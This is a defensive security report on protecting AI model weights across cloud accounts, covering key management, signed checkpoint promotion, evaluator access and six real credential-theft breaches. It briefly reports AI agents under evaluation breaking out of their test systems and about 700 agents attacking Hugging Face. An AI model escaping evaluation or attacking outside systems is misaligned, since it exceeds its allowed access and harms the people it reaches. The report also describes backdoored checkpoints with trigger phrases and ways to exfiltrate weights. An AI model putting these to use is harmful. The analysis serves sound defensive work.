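The providers do not recommend external keys to most customers. AWS warns that the added work and the risk of outages will usually outweigh the security benefit, and suggests alternatives such as importing a key that expires after a very short time. Microsoft says its version is meant to meet specific regulations, not to raise baseline security.

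### Response times and outages

An external key manager must respond quickly. AWS's *Create an external key store* sets a limit of 250 milliseconds per request and recommends a network round trip of at most 35 milliseconds. Google Cloud's *Reference architectures for Cloud External Key Manager* allows only 150 milliseconds.

AWS also says the key manager should be able to handle 1,800 requests a second, which may be hard to achieve. Thales, a key management company, reports in its *AWS XKS Performance Summary* that one of its test deployments responded within 250 milliseconds only up to about 500 requests a second.

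Suppose the lab stores a checkpoint as 1,000 files and starts 100 groups of inference machines at once. If each group makes one key request per file, the key manager receives 100,000 requests. Answering them would take about 56 seconds at 1,800 requests a second, or 200 seconds at 500. The lab could tolerate that delay, but if the machines sent all their requests at the same moment, many would time out and have to be resent.

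The effect of an outage depends on what a machine is doing at the time. The table shows the likely results, inferred from how envelope encryption works.

| Activity | While the key manager is unreachable |
|---|---|
| A training run in progress | It keeps computing but cannot save new checkpoints to storage that needs a new data key |
| A training run that has just crashed | It cannot reload its last checkpoint |
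| An inference server already answering users | It keeps working, because the weights are in memory |
| A new or restarted inference server | It cannot load the weights |

A short outage might therefore go almost unnoticed unless something else fails too. If a training machine broke down after two hours without a saved checkpoint, the lab would lose two hours of work on the entire cluster. Some AWS services briefly keep unencrypted data keys in memory, so they can keep working during an interruption. According to AWS's *Troubleshooting external key stores*, AWS also retries failed requests automatically if the proxy has been reliable over the previous few minutes; otherwise, it returns an error.

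Google Cloud's *Cloud External Key Manager Service Level Agreement (SLA)* sets a target of 99.9% monthly uptime, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime. Failures of the customer's own key manager add to that. Google Cloud advises running at least two copies of the key manager, each on at least three machines. AWS warns against circular dependencies. For example, if the proxy's disk were encrypted with a key that only the proxy could reach, the proxy could not restart after a failure.

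The example lab could reasonably compromise by using external keys only in the weights account. Programs seldom read finished checkpoints there, so a key outage would delay a few copies and the saving of new models. Training and inference could continue with ordinary keys, but their copies of the weights would lack the extra protection.

### An administrator of the weights account

On AWS, an attacker with full rights in the weights account can download every checkpoint but cannot decrypt them just by changing the bucket's policy. The attacker could still get around this in two indirect ways.

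The attacker could take over a role in the weights account that already has permission to decrypt. The example lab has such a role because the provider's copying service must decrypt each checkpoint before re-encrypting it for another account. The key team could limit this risk by creating a grant for each approved copy and revoking it afterwards.

The attacker could also change the bucket's default master key to one they control. Existing checkpoints would stay safe, but the attacker could read any new ones that the storage service encrypted with that key. To prevent this, the training job should name the correct key in every upload, or encrypt each checkpoint before uploading it.

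Neither measure stops the attacker from deleting the checkpoints, so the lab still needs a backup that the weights team cannot erase.

### A cloud employee with a legal order

If a government orders the cloud provider to hand over the weights, keeping the master key in a separate account barely helps, because the provider runs both accounts. Its hardware security modules may prevent anyone from extracting the key, but the provider also runs the software that controls when the key is used.

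With an external key store, the provider must send a request to the lab's key manager before it can decrypt a stored checkpoint. The lab can log or refuse each request, and it can block all new requests by disconnecting the key manager.

However, the lab has to rely on information from the provider to decide which requests to refuse. Google's systems generate the reason codes, so a provider willing to mislabel a request could make it look routine. Refusing broadly can also block requests that Google's own systems initiate, which Google Cloud warns makes its services less reliable and hampers recovery from outages.

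Key Access Justifications also applies only when stored data is decrypted. Once an inference server has loaded the weights, they remain unencrypted in the provider's memory unless the lab uses confidential computing. A provider employee who could read that memory would not need to request a key. Microsoft has begun to address staff access separately by having a European partner oversee its engineers' remote logins to the systems of customers in Europe, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud*.

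### A hijacked inference server

An inference server needs readable weights to answer users, so the lab must give it permission to decrypt them. An attacker who controls the server can fetch the encrypted checkpoint and use that permission to decrypt it. The key service would approve the decryption request because it comes from an authorized identity, and an external key store would approve it for the same reason.

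The attacker can obtain a data key without stealing the master key. Microsoft points out that anyone who can use the decryption function can expose a data key by sending its encrypted copy to the service. With client-side encryption, the service's reply is only 32 bytes long but can decrypt an entire file. The attacker can save it and decrypt the file later on another machine. Revoking the server's permission after that prevents the attacker from obtaining other data keys, but the saved one still works.

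Separate keys still limit which models an attacker can steal. In the example lab, the inference servers can decrypt only the released models stored in their own account, so the attacker cannot use the servers' permissions to read research checkpoints. The log of key requests may also help investigators identify which files the attacker opened. But the lab has to rely on other protections, such as egress limits, for the models that the server is supposed to run.

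### Releasing keys only to attested hardware

Ordinary key policies check who is asking for a key. Attestation lets the key service check what software is running on the machine as well. The details vary between systems, but the process generally works like this:

1. When the machine starts, its hardware computes a fingerprint of the software that it loads.
2. The hardware signs the fingerprint, together with a new public key that belongs to the protected environment.
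3. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list that the lab has approved.
4. If they match, the key service encrypts the data key with the public key, so that only the protected environment can read it.

An attacker who stole the inference server's credentials could no longer use them from a laptop. They also could not replace the inference program with one that saves the weights to a file, because the fingerprint would change. The lab would have to use client-side encryption, because a storage service that decrypted the files itself would send readable weights to any machine with permission.

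Attestation is less useful against a flaw in the approved program. If an attacker exploits the program after it starts, the fingerprint is still correct and the weights are already in memory. The lab also has to protect the list of approved fingerprints. An intruder in the account used for software builds might alter the inference program before the lab approves it, and the key service would then release keys to the altered version.

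By 2026, all three providers offered some form of attested key release. AWS first supported it for Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated environments without access to accelerators, and in 2025 extended attestation to whole machines, including those with accelerators. Azure calls its version secure key release, and Google Cloud offers one through Confidential Space. Attested key release was probably not yet routine for model weights, since Gekker and colleagues' respondents still ranked confidential hardware as a priority.

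Inference is probably the best place for a lab to start, because many servers run the same program, which changes only with each release. Research would be much harder, because almost every experiment would need a new approved fingerprint.

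## Moving checkpoints from training to evaluation and inference

The example lab's weights account runs no machines, so the lab has to copy a finished checkpoint to another account before anyone can test it or serve it to users. Each copy needs an identity that can read the file at the source, an identity that can write it at the destination, and permission to use the encryption keys on both sides. These permissions often stay in place, creating a lasting trust relationship between the accounts, because keeping them is easier than setting them up again for the next model.

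If a lab copies checkpoints 24 times a year and each copy takes an hour, permanent permissions would allow copying during all 8,760 hours of the year, while one-time permissions would allow it during only 24. One-time permissions would stop a thief who arrives between copies, but not one who can wait for the next copy or trigger one.

### Four ways to deliver a model

| Design | Who reads and decrypts the source file | Who writes at the destination | What an intruder gains |
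|---|---|---|---|
| The destination pulls | A role in the destination account | The same role | In the destination: every source file that the role can read |
| The source pushes | A role in the source account | The same role | In the source: a way to plant files in the destination |
| A transfer account copies | A role in the transfer account | The same role | In the transfer account: both the source files and a way to plant new ones |
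| Callers use an interface | A server in the account that holds the model | Nobody, because no file moves | In the caller's account: the model's answers, but not its weights |

Having the source account push checkpoints is usually better for keeping weights secret than letting the destination account pull them. The source account already holds the files, so an intruder there gains little from being able to send them to the lab's other accounts. If the inference account could pull files, an attacker who broke into it over the internet could try to fetch unreleased models.

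Pulling is better than pushing for keeping bad files out, because the source cannot write to the destination. The example lab pushes, so it needs some other protection against planted files. It sends each model to an intake bucket in the inference account. The inference servers cannot read this bucket, and a program there checks the files before releasing them.

A transfer account reduces the number of trust relationships when many accounts exchange models. Three sources and four destinations could need 12 direct relationships, but would need only seven if every copy goes through one transfer account. But an intruder in that account could read from all three sources and write to all four destinations. The example lab has only one source of finished models, so it would gain little from this design.

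With an interface, the weights stay on a server and other accounts send requests to that server. This suits evaluation because test machines often run risky code. In OpenAI's July incident, the models under test used the systems around them to break out. The example lab could put its model servers in one evaluation account and its test machines in another, so a program that took over a test machine would find no weights there. The program might still attack the model server through the interface.

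### Cross-account import on AWS

AWS's *How to configure cross-account model deployment using Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import* (2025) is a detailed example of the pull design. A research team keeps its weights in a bucket in one account, and a hosting team serves them through Bedrock from another. An administrator of both accounts sets up the import like this:

1. In the research account, the administrator changes the bucket's policy so that an import role in the hosting account can list and read the files.
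2. If the files are encrypted with the research team's own key, the administrator also lets the import role decrypt with that key.
3. In the hosting account, the administrator allows only Bedrock to assume the import role, and only for import jobs in that account and Region. The role can read the bucket only if the research account owns it.
4. Bedrock imports the model under this role. If the hosting team has chosen its own key, Bedrock encrypts the imported copy with it.

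The limits in step 3 protect against confused deputies. The ownership condition also helps keep out planted models. If the research team deleted the bucket and a stranger created a new one with the same name, the import would fail.

The guide's sample bucket policy is less strict, accepting any role in the hosting account whose name begins with the import role's name. AWS's *Cross-account access to Amazon S3 bucket for custom model import jobs* has a safer version that names one exact role.

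If an import fails, AWS tells the administrator to let their own identity assume the import role and try listing or copying files from the bucket. This gives a person direct access to weights that only Bedrock was supposed to read, and the guide has no step for undoing the change. The cleanup instructions cover only deleting the imported model, so a team that followed them would leave the import role able to read and decrypt files in the research team's bucket, including any models added later.

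### Sharing a model within Bedrock

Customers who fine-tune a model inside Bedrock can share it with another account. According to AWS's *Bridging the gap between development and production*, both accounts must belong to the same organization, and customers cannot share base or imported models this way. The recipient accepts the share, then copies the model to the Region where it will run. AWS stores the model throughout, so neither team handles the weight files.

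Anyone with permission to share a model within the organization could send it to an account that an intruder already controls. The lab should therefore restrict this permission as tightly as permission to read the weights.

If the model is encrypted with the customer's own key, the recipient also needs permission to decrypt it. AWS's post on model sharing suggests naming the recipient's account in the key policy, while the sample policy in AWS's encryption documentation names a single role. Naming a single role is safer for weights, as it is in trust policies. The recipient can choose a new key for the copy, as AWS's *Copy a model to a Region* explains.

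Bedrock's grant ends with the copy job, but the owner still has to remove the recipient's permission from the key policy. AWS's *Revoke access to a shared model* describes how to withdraw the share itself. This probably does not affect a copy the recipient has already made, especially if the recipient encrypted it with a different key.

### A promotion in the example lab

Suppose the example lab wants to release a new version of model B. The finished checkpoint is in the weights account, and the serving team needs it in the inference account.

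The lab starts protecting the model against tampering while it is still in the training account. When training ends, the training job writes and signs a manifest that lists the hash of every file in the checkpoint. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check. The evaluation team tests a copy of the same files and then signs the manifest too. The two private keys are in the keys account, and each signer can use only its own.

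The lab plans to serve model B at 4 bits per parameter, so its weights will take up 0.5 TB. The training job has to round the weights before it signs them, because rounding changes every file. If the serving team rounded them later, the hashes would no longer match and the evaluation team would have tested a slightly different model from the one being served.

The promotion then works as follows:

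1. An operator on the serving team requests the model, identifying it by its manifest, and names the destination.
2. A member of the weights team calls the operator to confirm the request, and a second member approves it. Anthropic, another AI developer, and RAND have both described approval rules of this general kind.
3. The approval system checks both signatures on the manifest.
4. Two members of the key team create two grants for the copying role. One lets it decrypt with model B's key for the weights account, and the other lets it encrypt with model B's key for the inference account.
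5. The provider's copying service decrypts the files, re-encrypts them with the inference account's key and writes them to the intake bucket.
6. A checking program in the inference account recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed manifest. If they match, it moves the files to the bucket that the servers read.
7. The key team revokes both grants.
8. The approval system sends the log archive a record of the request, the approvers and the manifest. The provider's logging service adds its own records of the grants and file reads.

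The check in step 6 is fairly quick. A processor core that hashes one gigabyte per second would take about eight minutes to hash 0.5 TB, and eight such cores working on separate files would take about one minute.

The lab should automatically compare the two sets of records in step 8 and raise an alarm if a file read has no matching request or a grant stays open for more than two hours. AWS's sample log entry for a grant includes the role that requested it, the session name, and the time. If the key team puts the request number in the session name, investigators can match each grant to its approval. AWS's *Providing developers and data scientists with secure access to generative AI FMs* also recommends using central logs to raise alerts about file access and policy changes.

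Each promotion involves five people: one operator, two members of the weights team and two of the key team. That seems acceptable for a couple of releases a month. It would be much harder to sustain for research copies if 200 researchers made requests every day, so the lab would probably have to use a lighter procedure for those copies and accept more risk.

### What an attacker gains at each step

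| What the attacker controls | What the attacker gains | What still limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's login | Possible delivery of a model to an account that the operator can enter | The weights team's call to the real operator |
| Two weights team members | Approval for any model, and control of the copying role | The key team has to create the grants |
| The training job's signing role | A valid training signature on an altered model | The evaluation team's tests and signature |
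| Two key team members | Permission for any role to decrypt | They cannot download the encrypted files |
| The copying role during a copy | Every model B checkpoint in the weights account | Models A and C have other keys |
| The checking program | Release of an altered model to the servers | Any further check when a server loads the model |
| The copying role after someone forgets to revoke a grant | The same checkpoints, for as long as the grant lasts | The alarm for old grants |
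| The logging settings | Later copies that leave no record | A policy that forbids changes to the logs |

The copy is the most dangerous step because the grants apply to a key that protects all the finished checkpoints of model B, not only the one the lab is releasing. An attacker who controls the copying role at that time could send all of them to a bucket outside the lab. An organization-wide policy that forbids writing to outside buckets would block the obvious route. The lab could also give each release its own key, which would limit the loss to one checkpoint but leave the key team with more keys to manage.

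After step 6, an attacker could also steal the released model by hijacking an inference server, without interfering with the promotion at all.

### Planting an altered checkpoint

An attacker who can write to the destination might replace the model instead of stealing it. The simplest attack is to plant a file in a checkpoint format that can contain program code. The code runs when a server opens the file, and could give the attacker control of the server and of every model the server can decrypt. Safetensors, the format AWS specifies for imports to Bedrock, stores weights without executable code. A lab should allow only formats like this, although a flaw in the program that reads the file could still let an attacker in.

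The attacker could also change the weights themselves. For example, further training might make a model behave normally except when a user enters a particular phrase. If the attacker did this after the training job signed the manifest, the hashes would not match and the checking program would reject the model. If the attacker did it before the job signed the manifest, both signatures could be valid. The evaluation team would then have to discover the hidden behaviour, which might be very difficult without knowing the phrase.

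Third, an attacker could deliver a genuine but unsuitable checkpoint, such as a version of model B from before the lab trained it to refuse dangerous requests. If the evaluation team had tested and signed that version for research purposes, its signatures would still be valid. The manifest should therefore include the version number and the approved use, and the inference servers should load only the manifest named in the current release. The lab also needs a way to withdraw approval from old versions.

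The servers should check the manifest and hashes again when they load a model. Otherwise an attacker could replace the files in the servers' bucket after the checking program had finished. The list of approved manifests and the public keys should be stored where the inference account's administrators cannot change them, because anyone who could replace both could make the servers accept any file.

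### Bedrock's deployment accounts

A lab that offers its models through Bedrock gives AWS full control of the inference account. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS keeps a dedicated deployment account for each model provider, which the provider cannot access. According to older AWS documentation quoted on AWS re:Post, a question-and-answer site, each provider uploaded its models to an "escrow account", and Bedrock's inference account had permission to call them.

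This separation protects the Bedrock copy from many break-ins at the lab. An attacker who took over the lab's entire AWS organization would not gain access to the deployment account. But the lab also cannot inspect that account or change its permissions, so it has to trust AWS to protect the weights. It has to trust every other cloud provider that holds a copy in the same way.

Poolside, an AI company whose models run on Bedrock, confirms that it has no access to its deployment account. It also says that the host storing its model can respond to requests but cannot start outbound connections. An intruder on that host therefore could not upload the weights directly to an outside server, but might try to hide them in the model's answers.

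AWS's newer inference system, Mantle, also limits what AWS staff can do. According to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, it has no remote login tools and gives staff no way to sign in to the underlying machines. The services that handle weights run on attested hardware, and the system accepts only signed software updates. AWS does not mention checking signatures on checkpoints. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* states that all Bedrock models now benefit from Mantle's design.

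Fine-tuning creates more copies for AWS to protect. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock FAQs* says that Bedrock copies the base model and trains that private copy for the customer. AWS Community's *Deep-dive within Amazon Bedrock security architecture* (2024), a summary of an AWS talk from the same year, says the trained version is stored in a storage bucket in the deployment account. So customers can adapt a lab's model without receiving its weights, and the lab can deliver the base model without seeing the customer's data.

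The lab also has a limited view of how people use its model. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS generally keeps all traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but does not share it with model providers. If someone tried to smuggle weights out in the model's answers to many fake users, the lab would probably have to rely on AWS to notice.

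### Outside evaluators and interpretability researchers

Many outside evaluators need only an interface for sending the model tasks and reading its answers, for example to test whether it will help with a cyberattack. But testing whether a thief could remove the model's refusals may require training the model further. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model computes its answers, need to read its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) and often need to change them while the model runs.

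The lab could add functions to the evaluator's interface that record the activations of a chosen layer, switch off part of the model or fine-tune a temporary copy. A server would run them and return only the results, so the evaluator would never receive the checkpoint file.

However, detailed results can reveal the weights. Suppose part of a layer multiplies an input x, a list of d numbers, by a square matrix of weights W to produce an output y:

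y = Wx

An evaluator who records d independent inputs and their outputs can arrange them as the columns of two matrices, X and Y, and calculate

W = YX⁻¹

X and Y are each the same size as W. If d is 16,384 and each number takes 2 bytes, each matrix is about 0.54 gigabytes, so the evaluator could recover the weights from about 1.1 gigabytes of activations. Rounding errors would make the result less exact, and other parts of a model are harder to recover this way. Even so, a lab that lets evaluators export activations freely may be giving away much of the model. Doing the analysis on the lab's machines and exporting only summaries would be safer.

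A fixed list of functions will not suit every researcher, because someone developing a new method may need to run their own code on the model. Code that runs on the machine holding the weights can usually read them, so the lab should treat that researcher as having access to a full copy. The lab could create a separate account with one model and no internet connection, inspect anything that leaves the account, and delete the account after the visit.

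An evaluator may also want to hide the tests from the lab, which could otherwise train the model to pass them. AWS describes a similar conflict in medicine, where a hospital wants to protect patient data and a model's owner wants to protect its weights. It suggests running the model in a Nitro Enclave, where neither side has to reveal its secret to the other. A frontier model needs accelerators, which these enclaves can't use, so it would have to run on a whole attested machine instead.

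The lab and the evaluator would first have to agree on the program that runs there. To avoid approving every experiment separately, they could approve a program that runs the evaluator's scripts privately and limits how much data leaves. A malicious script could still hide weights in its results, but the limit would slow their export. At 100 megabytes a day, exporting the 0.5 TB version of model B would take 5,000 days. If the strongest compression that Brown and colleagues tested successfully on a small model also worked at this scale, the export would still take 1,440 days.

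## Breaches that began with one engineer's credentials

Unlike the hypothetical attacks on the example lab, the six intrusions below are real. Each began with credentials stolen from one person or program. None of the victims reported losing model weights, but several had kept their important data separate from where the intruder got in, so the cases give some idea of when such divisions fail.

### LastPass, 2022

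LastPass sells a password manager, which keeps each customer's passwords in an encrypted vault that opens with a master password. In 2022 the company ran its main systems in physical data centres and kept backups in AWS storage buckets. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later fined LastPass's UK company £1.2 million over the theft of those backups. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) gives the fullest account of the theft.

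An intruder needed three secrets to read the backups:

- an AWS access key, to download the files
- a storage key, to decrypt them, which LastPass kept in encrypted form with its source code
- another key, to decrypt the storage key, which four senior employees kept in their work vaults.

In August 2022, an intruder took over a LastPass developer's company laptop and used the developer's logged-in session to enter the development environment. The intruder copied 14 of about 200 code repositories, which included an encrypted storage key. An AWS alarm went off on August 11, when the intruder tried commands that the developer's login had no permission to run. LastPass rebuilt the environment and replaced the secrets the intruder could read. It believed the storage key was safe because the key needed to decrypt it was stored elsewhere.

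On August 12, an intruder (possibly the same one) broke into the home computer of one of the four senior employees through an outdated version of Plex, a media streaming program. Malware recorded the engineer's master password as they typed it, and the intruder used a stolen cookie to get past the second login check. The engineer had linked their personal vault to their work vault, as was common at LastPass, so the same password opened both. The work vault held both secrets the intruder still needed. According to a LastPass statement quoted by Computer Weekly, the vault also held keys to other cloud storage and to some database backups.

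LastPass replaced its AWS access keys between August 16 and 18, but the intruder opened the engineer's vault again on August 19, 20 and 22. AWS logs show that the intruder copied the backups between August 19 and September 22.

Another AWS alarm went off on October 15. The staff who received it asked a mailing list for help, but only one person on the list worked for LastPass and the rest worked for a sister business. Nobody was sure who should investigate, and LastPass's security operations team did not hear about the alarm for 18 days.

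The intruder got the email addresses of 1.6 million UK customers and the encrypted vault contents of 1.2 million. Those contents had another layer of encryption, based on each customer's master password, which LastPass never stores. The ICO found no evidence that the intruder had read them. A second database, a backup of customers' login secrets, lacked this extra layer. LastPass's chief executive, Toubba (2023), says in *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions* that the company had encrypted the backup and stored the key separately, but the intruder stole the key too.

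The example lab's layout would probably have stopped this attack before it reached the finished checkpoints. The lab's master keys never leave the key service, so nobody can save one in a password manager. An intruder with one weights team member's login could not enter the weights account alone, and members of the key team cannot download the encrypted files.

The lab does have some permanent secrets, though, such as the emergency logins that work without its login providers. If one engineer saved both halves of an emergency credential in the same vault, the lab would be repeating LastPass's mistake. The lab's backup of its checkpoints needs the same protection as the originals. According to Toubba, the LastPass intruder took data from backups without ever entering the production systems.

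### CircleCI, 2022

CircleCI builds and tests software for other companies, many of which give it credentials for their own cloud accounts. In December 2022 an intruder stole a large number of these. In its report on the incident, CircleCI (2023) gives the following dates:

- **December 16:** Malware infected an engineer's laptop, and the company's antivirus software missed it. The malware stole the cookie for a session in which the engineer had already passed two-factor login.
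- **December 19:** The intruder, using the session from another location, explored CircleCI's systems.
- **December 22:** The intruder copied customers' keys, tokens and other settings from production databases.
- **December 29:** A customer reported suspicious activity.
- **January 4:** CircleCI cut off the engineer's access.

The intruder could use the engineer's session to reach production systems because the engineer's job included creating access tokens for them. CircleCI had encrypted the stored data, but the intruder took the encryption keys from a running program. When CircleCI published its report, fewer than five customers had told the company about break-ins to their own systems.

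The nearest equivalent to this engineer in the example lab is one of the 12 operators who can enter the inference account. An intruder with an operator's live session might be able to copy the released models, and encryption would help no more than it did at CircleCI. The lab's logs would record the theft, but the account layout probably wouldn't prevent it. The unreleased models would be safer because the inference account cannot read the weights account.

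After the breach, CircleCI restricted production access to a small number of employees and made them prove their identity again before using it. It also planned to make permissions expire sooner. The example lab could require its operators to touch a hardware key before each action that exposes weight files. This would stop an intruder who had copied only the cookie, though one who controlled the laptop might wait for the operator to touch the key.

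If a lab had been a CircleCI customer and had stored a permanent AWS key there, the intruder could have used that key until someone replaced it. CircleCI now recommends workload identity federation instead of permanent keys. In the example lab, a stolen build key would give access only to the software builds account, but the intruder could then try to alter the packages that four other accounts install.

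### Microsoft, 2023–24

Microsoft had divided its systems more firmly than either of these companies had, but the intruder still got from a test tenant in Entra to corporate email in another tenant.

Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US and UK governments identify as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to the company's first notice (Microsoft, 2024), the group began a password spray in late November 2023, trying a few common passwords on many accounts. It found the password of an old test account that had no second login check.

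The company's guidance for other victims, Microsoft (2024), explains how the group reached the corporate directory:

1. The group used the test account to take over an old test application.
2. This application had extensive permissions in Microsoft's corporate environment.
3. The group created more applications, along with a new user account that approved them in the corporate environment.
4. It used the old test application to give the new ones a role that allows access to mailboxes.
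5. The new applications signed in to the email service and read employees' mail.

Microsoft detected the attack on January 12, 2024, six or seven weeks after it began. Midnight Blizzard had read the emails of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff, and had taken some of those emails with their attachments. At first the group was looking for what Microsoft knew about it. Microsoft published these findings while it was still investigating, so its early list of losses may be incomplete.

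Multifactor authentication on the test account would have blocked the password spray, and Microsoft says its current rules would require it. But the old application was the more serious weakness, because anyone who got into the test tenant by any route could have used it. The group also sent its traffic through many home internet connections, which made it hard for Microsoft to identify the intruder by IP address.

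The example lab's layout would have stopped a similar attack if the list of accounts that may call one another were complete. Neither the research account nor the evaluation account has permission to read the weights account, so an intruder in either one could not reach the weights by taking over an application there. But a lab that has tested software for several years may well have forgotten some permissions. For example, an engineer might have let a test program read one checkpoint in 2024 and then moved to another team.

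A second directory for the weights, keys and management accounts would not help if a program in the main directory had permissions in the second one. Microsoft advises customers to review every identity's permissions, paying most attention to identities that are unknown or no longer in use. The example lab would compare the permissions in force with those on the list and delete any that are not listed.

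The layout would not have protected the lab's email, which is outside all nine accounts. An intruder could learn from employees' messages who approves checkpoint requests and when the next release is due, and the messages sometimes contain passwords.

### Safe and Bybit, 2025

Safe makes a cryptocurrency wallet that requires several people to approve each transfer. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange that used the wallet, even though Bybit's employees had to approve the transfer.

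Elastic's *Bit ByBit*, in which a security company recreates the attack in a test environment, includes a timeline based on several investigators' reports:

- **February 4:** A Safe developer ran a malicious program, and the hackers took over the developer's Mac.
- **February 5:** The hackers used the developer's active AWS session to enter Safe's cloud systems. They tried to register their own device for multi-factor login but failed.
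- **February 5–17:** They probably explored the AWS environment.
- **February 19:** An archived copy of Safe's web application contained malicious code.
- **February 21:** Bybit's staff approved what looked like a routine transfer, and the hackers received about 400,000 ether. They then removed the code.

The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) quotes Safe's statement that the hackers hijacked session tokens to bypass multi-factor login. According to Elastic, these tokens last 12 hours, and the hackers were active in AWS for about two weeks, so they presumably had to keep stealing new ones. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* adds that they timed their activity to match the developer's working hours, which would have made it harder to notice.

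It is less clear which permission let the hackers change the web application. Heise's *Billion-dollar coup* reports that the developer was one of the few employees with a higher level of access, and that the hackers deleted evidence from the laptop. Elastic lists the developer's exact AWS permissions as unknown. So the public record does not show whether Safe kept its web application in a separate account, or whether that would have helped.

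Investigators found no break-in at Bybit itself. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports interim findings that the malicious code targeted Bybit specifically. Elastic says the code ran only for transfers from Bybit's wallet and one address the hackers controlled. Bybit required several approvals, but the approvers apparently all relied on the same altered web page.

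The example lab could have the same problem when it promotes a model. Two members of the weights team must approve each copy, and they presumably read the request on a screen. If the software builds account supplies the program that displays requests, an intruder with one build engineer's session could try to alter that program. The approvers might then see a request to send model B to the inference account while the approval system processed a request to send model C to the research account. Calling the operator would not expose the switch, because the operator did ask for model B.

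The key team would have provided some protection because it creates the decryption grants. If it had granted access only to model B's keys, an attempt to copy model C would have failed. This works only if the key team reads the request through different software. The lab should also enforce the list of allowed destinations with an organization-wide policy, which does not depend on what anyone sees on a screen. Without these measures, the layout would at best have slowed this attack.

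### Eight minutes inside an AWS account

The intruders in the cases above took days or weeks. An attack on an unnamed AWS customer on November 28, 2025, was much faster. Brucato and Clark (2026) describe it in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, using records from Sysdig, the cloud security company where they work.

The intruder found a test user's credentials in a public storage bucket that held data for AI models. The test user could read most of the account and change the code of existing Lambda functions. One of those functions ran under a role with full administrator rights. The intruder replaced that function's code and, on the third attempt, made it create new credentials for an administrator. The intruder went from stealing the test user's credentials to running the successful version in eight minutes.

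The "tuning job" path in the example lab worked the same way. The test user was not an administrator but could change a program that had an administrator's permissions.

Brucato and Clark count 19 identities in the attack because they treat each session as a separate identity. The intruder acted as five users and, over 14 sessions, six roles. Switching between them and changing the internet address for each request made the activity harder to follow. The intruder copied passwords, logs, code and files, ran AI models at the victim's expense and briefly rented a machine with eight accelerators.

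The comments in the code were in Serbian, and several details suggest that the intruder used a language model. For example, the intruder tried to enter accounts with made-up numbers, such as 123456789012, and wrote a script that tried to download code from a web address that does not exist.

The account belonged to an AWS organization, and the intruder also tried to get into other accounts. Brucato and Clark list several failed attempts and no successful ones. One attempt failed because the intruder tried to enter the management account through a role that AWS creates only in the accounts beneath it.

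The account boundary therefore seems to have held, but everything inside the account was lost. In the example lab, a similar attack on the research account would expose the working copies of all three model families. If the intruder needed eight minutes to become an administrator and another seven to copy a trillion-parameter model, stored at 4 bits per parameter, over a 10-gigabit link, the theft would take 15 minutes. The lab's logs would record it, but a security engineer would hardly have time to respond before the copy finished.

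The March 2026 breach of the European Commission was slower and began with a stolen key that had wider permissions. According to CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, the Commission had installed a compromised version of Trivy, a security scanner, through a normal software update. On March 19 the intruder obtained an AWS key with management rights over other Commission accounts. The Commission received its first alerts on March 24 and disabled the key the next day.

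By then the intruder had taken data from websites belonging to up to 71 clients of the Commission's web hosting service. The compressed files totaled 91.7 GB, a little under a fifth as large as model B's 0.5 TB version. CERT-EU found no sign that the intruder had entered other accounts, although the key could have allowed it. This is weak evidence that the account boundary stopped the intruder, who may have found enough in the first account.

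In the example lab, a compromised scanner might give an intruder a key from the software builds account or the security tooling account. Neither key would give access to the finished checkpoints, but one from the builds account would again put the lab's shared packages at risk.

The intruder may also be an AI agent that the lab itself is testing. In July 2026, agents under evaluation reached OpenAI's research computers, according to OpenAI. Roughly 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face that month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

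### The boundary that mattered in each case

The last column is a judgement about the example lab rather than a finding by any investigator.

| Case | Boundary that mattered | Why it failed or held | Time | Effect of the example lab's layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastPass | Between the backups and their keys | Failed: one engineer's vault held the missing keys | 7 days from the home computer to the first copying | Stops the theft of finished checkpoints, unless one person holds both sets of credentials |
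| CircleCI | Between employees' logins and production | Failed: a live session belonged to someone who could create production tokens | 6 days from infection to theft | Records the theft of released models; protects unreleased ones in the weights account |
| Microsoft | Between the test and corporate directories | Failed: an old test application had corporate permissions | 6 or 7 weeks before detection | Stops it, if no forgotten permissions exist |
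| Safe and Bybit | Between Safe's web application and Bybit's approvers | Failed: a live session led to altered code that the approvers trusted | 17 days from infection to theft | Slows it at best, unless approvers use independent software |
| Unnamed AWS customer | Between one account and the rest of the organization | Apparently held | 8 minutes to administrator rights | Records the theft of research copies; protects other accounts |
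| European Commission | Between one account and the others | No crossing found, although the key allowed it | 5 days to the first alerts | Blocks direct entry to the weights account, but not altered packages |

A lab cannot use these cases to estimate how often account separation works, because published breaches are a biased sample. Companies seldom announce an intrusion that a boundary stopped, so failures are probably over-represented. The sample also omits thefts that nobody noticed, and CircleCI might have taken longer to discover the theft from its systems if a customer had not alerted it.

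The reasons for publishing also affect which cases become known. The ICO investigated LastPass because the stolen files contained personal data, and CircleCI had to warn its customers to replace their keys. Bybit's $1.5 billion loss would have been hard to hide. Model weights usually contain no customer records, and a stolen copy leaves the original in place, so a lab whose weights were stolen might have no such reason to tell anyone. Sysdig and Elastic sell tools for detecting attacks like the ones they describe, which gives them a reason to publish the dramatic ones.

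## How finely to divide the accounts

In the eight-minute attack and the European Commission breach, the intruders apparently took nothing from the victims' other accounts. If account boundaries usually hold this well, a lab could limit its losses by making each account smaller. AWS says a customer may need from a few accounts to thousands, and it does not charge for the accounts themselves. The example lab could therefore replace its nine accounts with thirty or three hundred, but this would protect the weights only if it changed what a thief can reach.

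### Mapping what an attacker can reach

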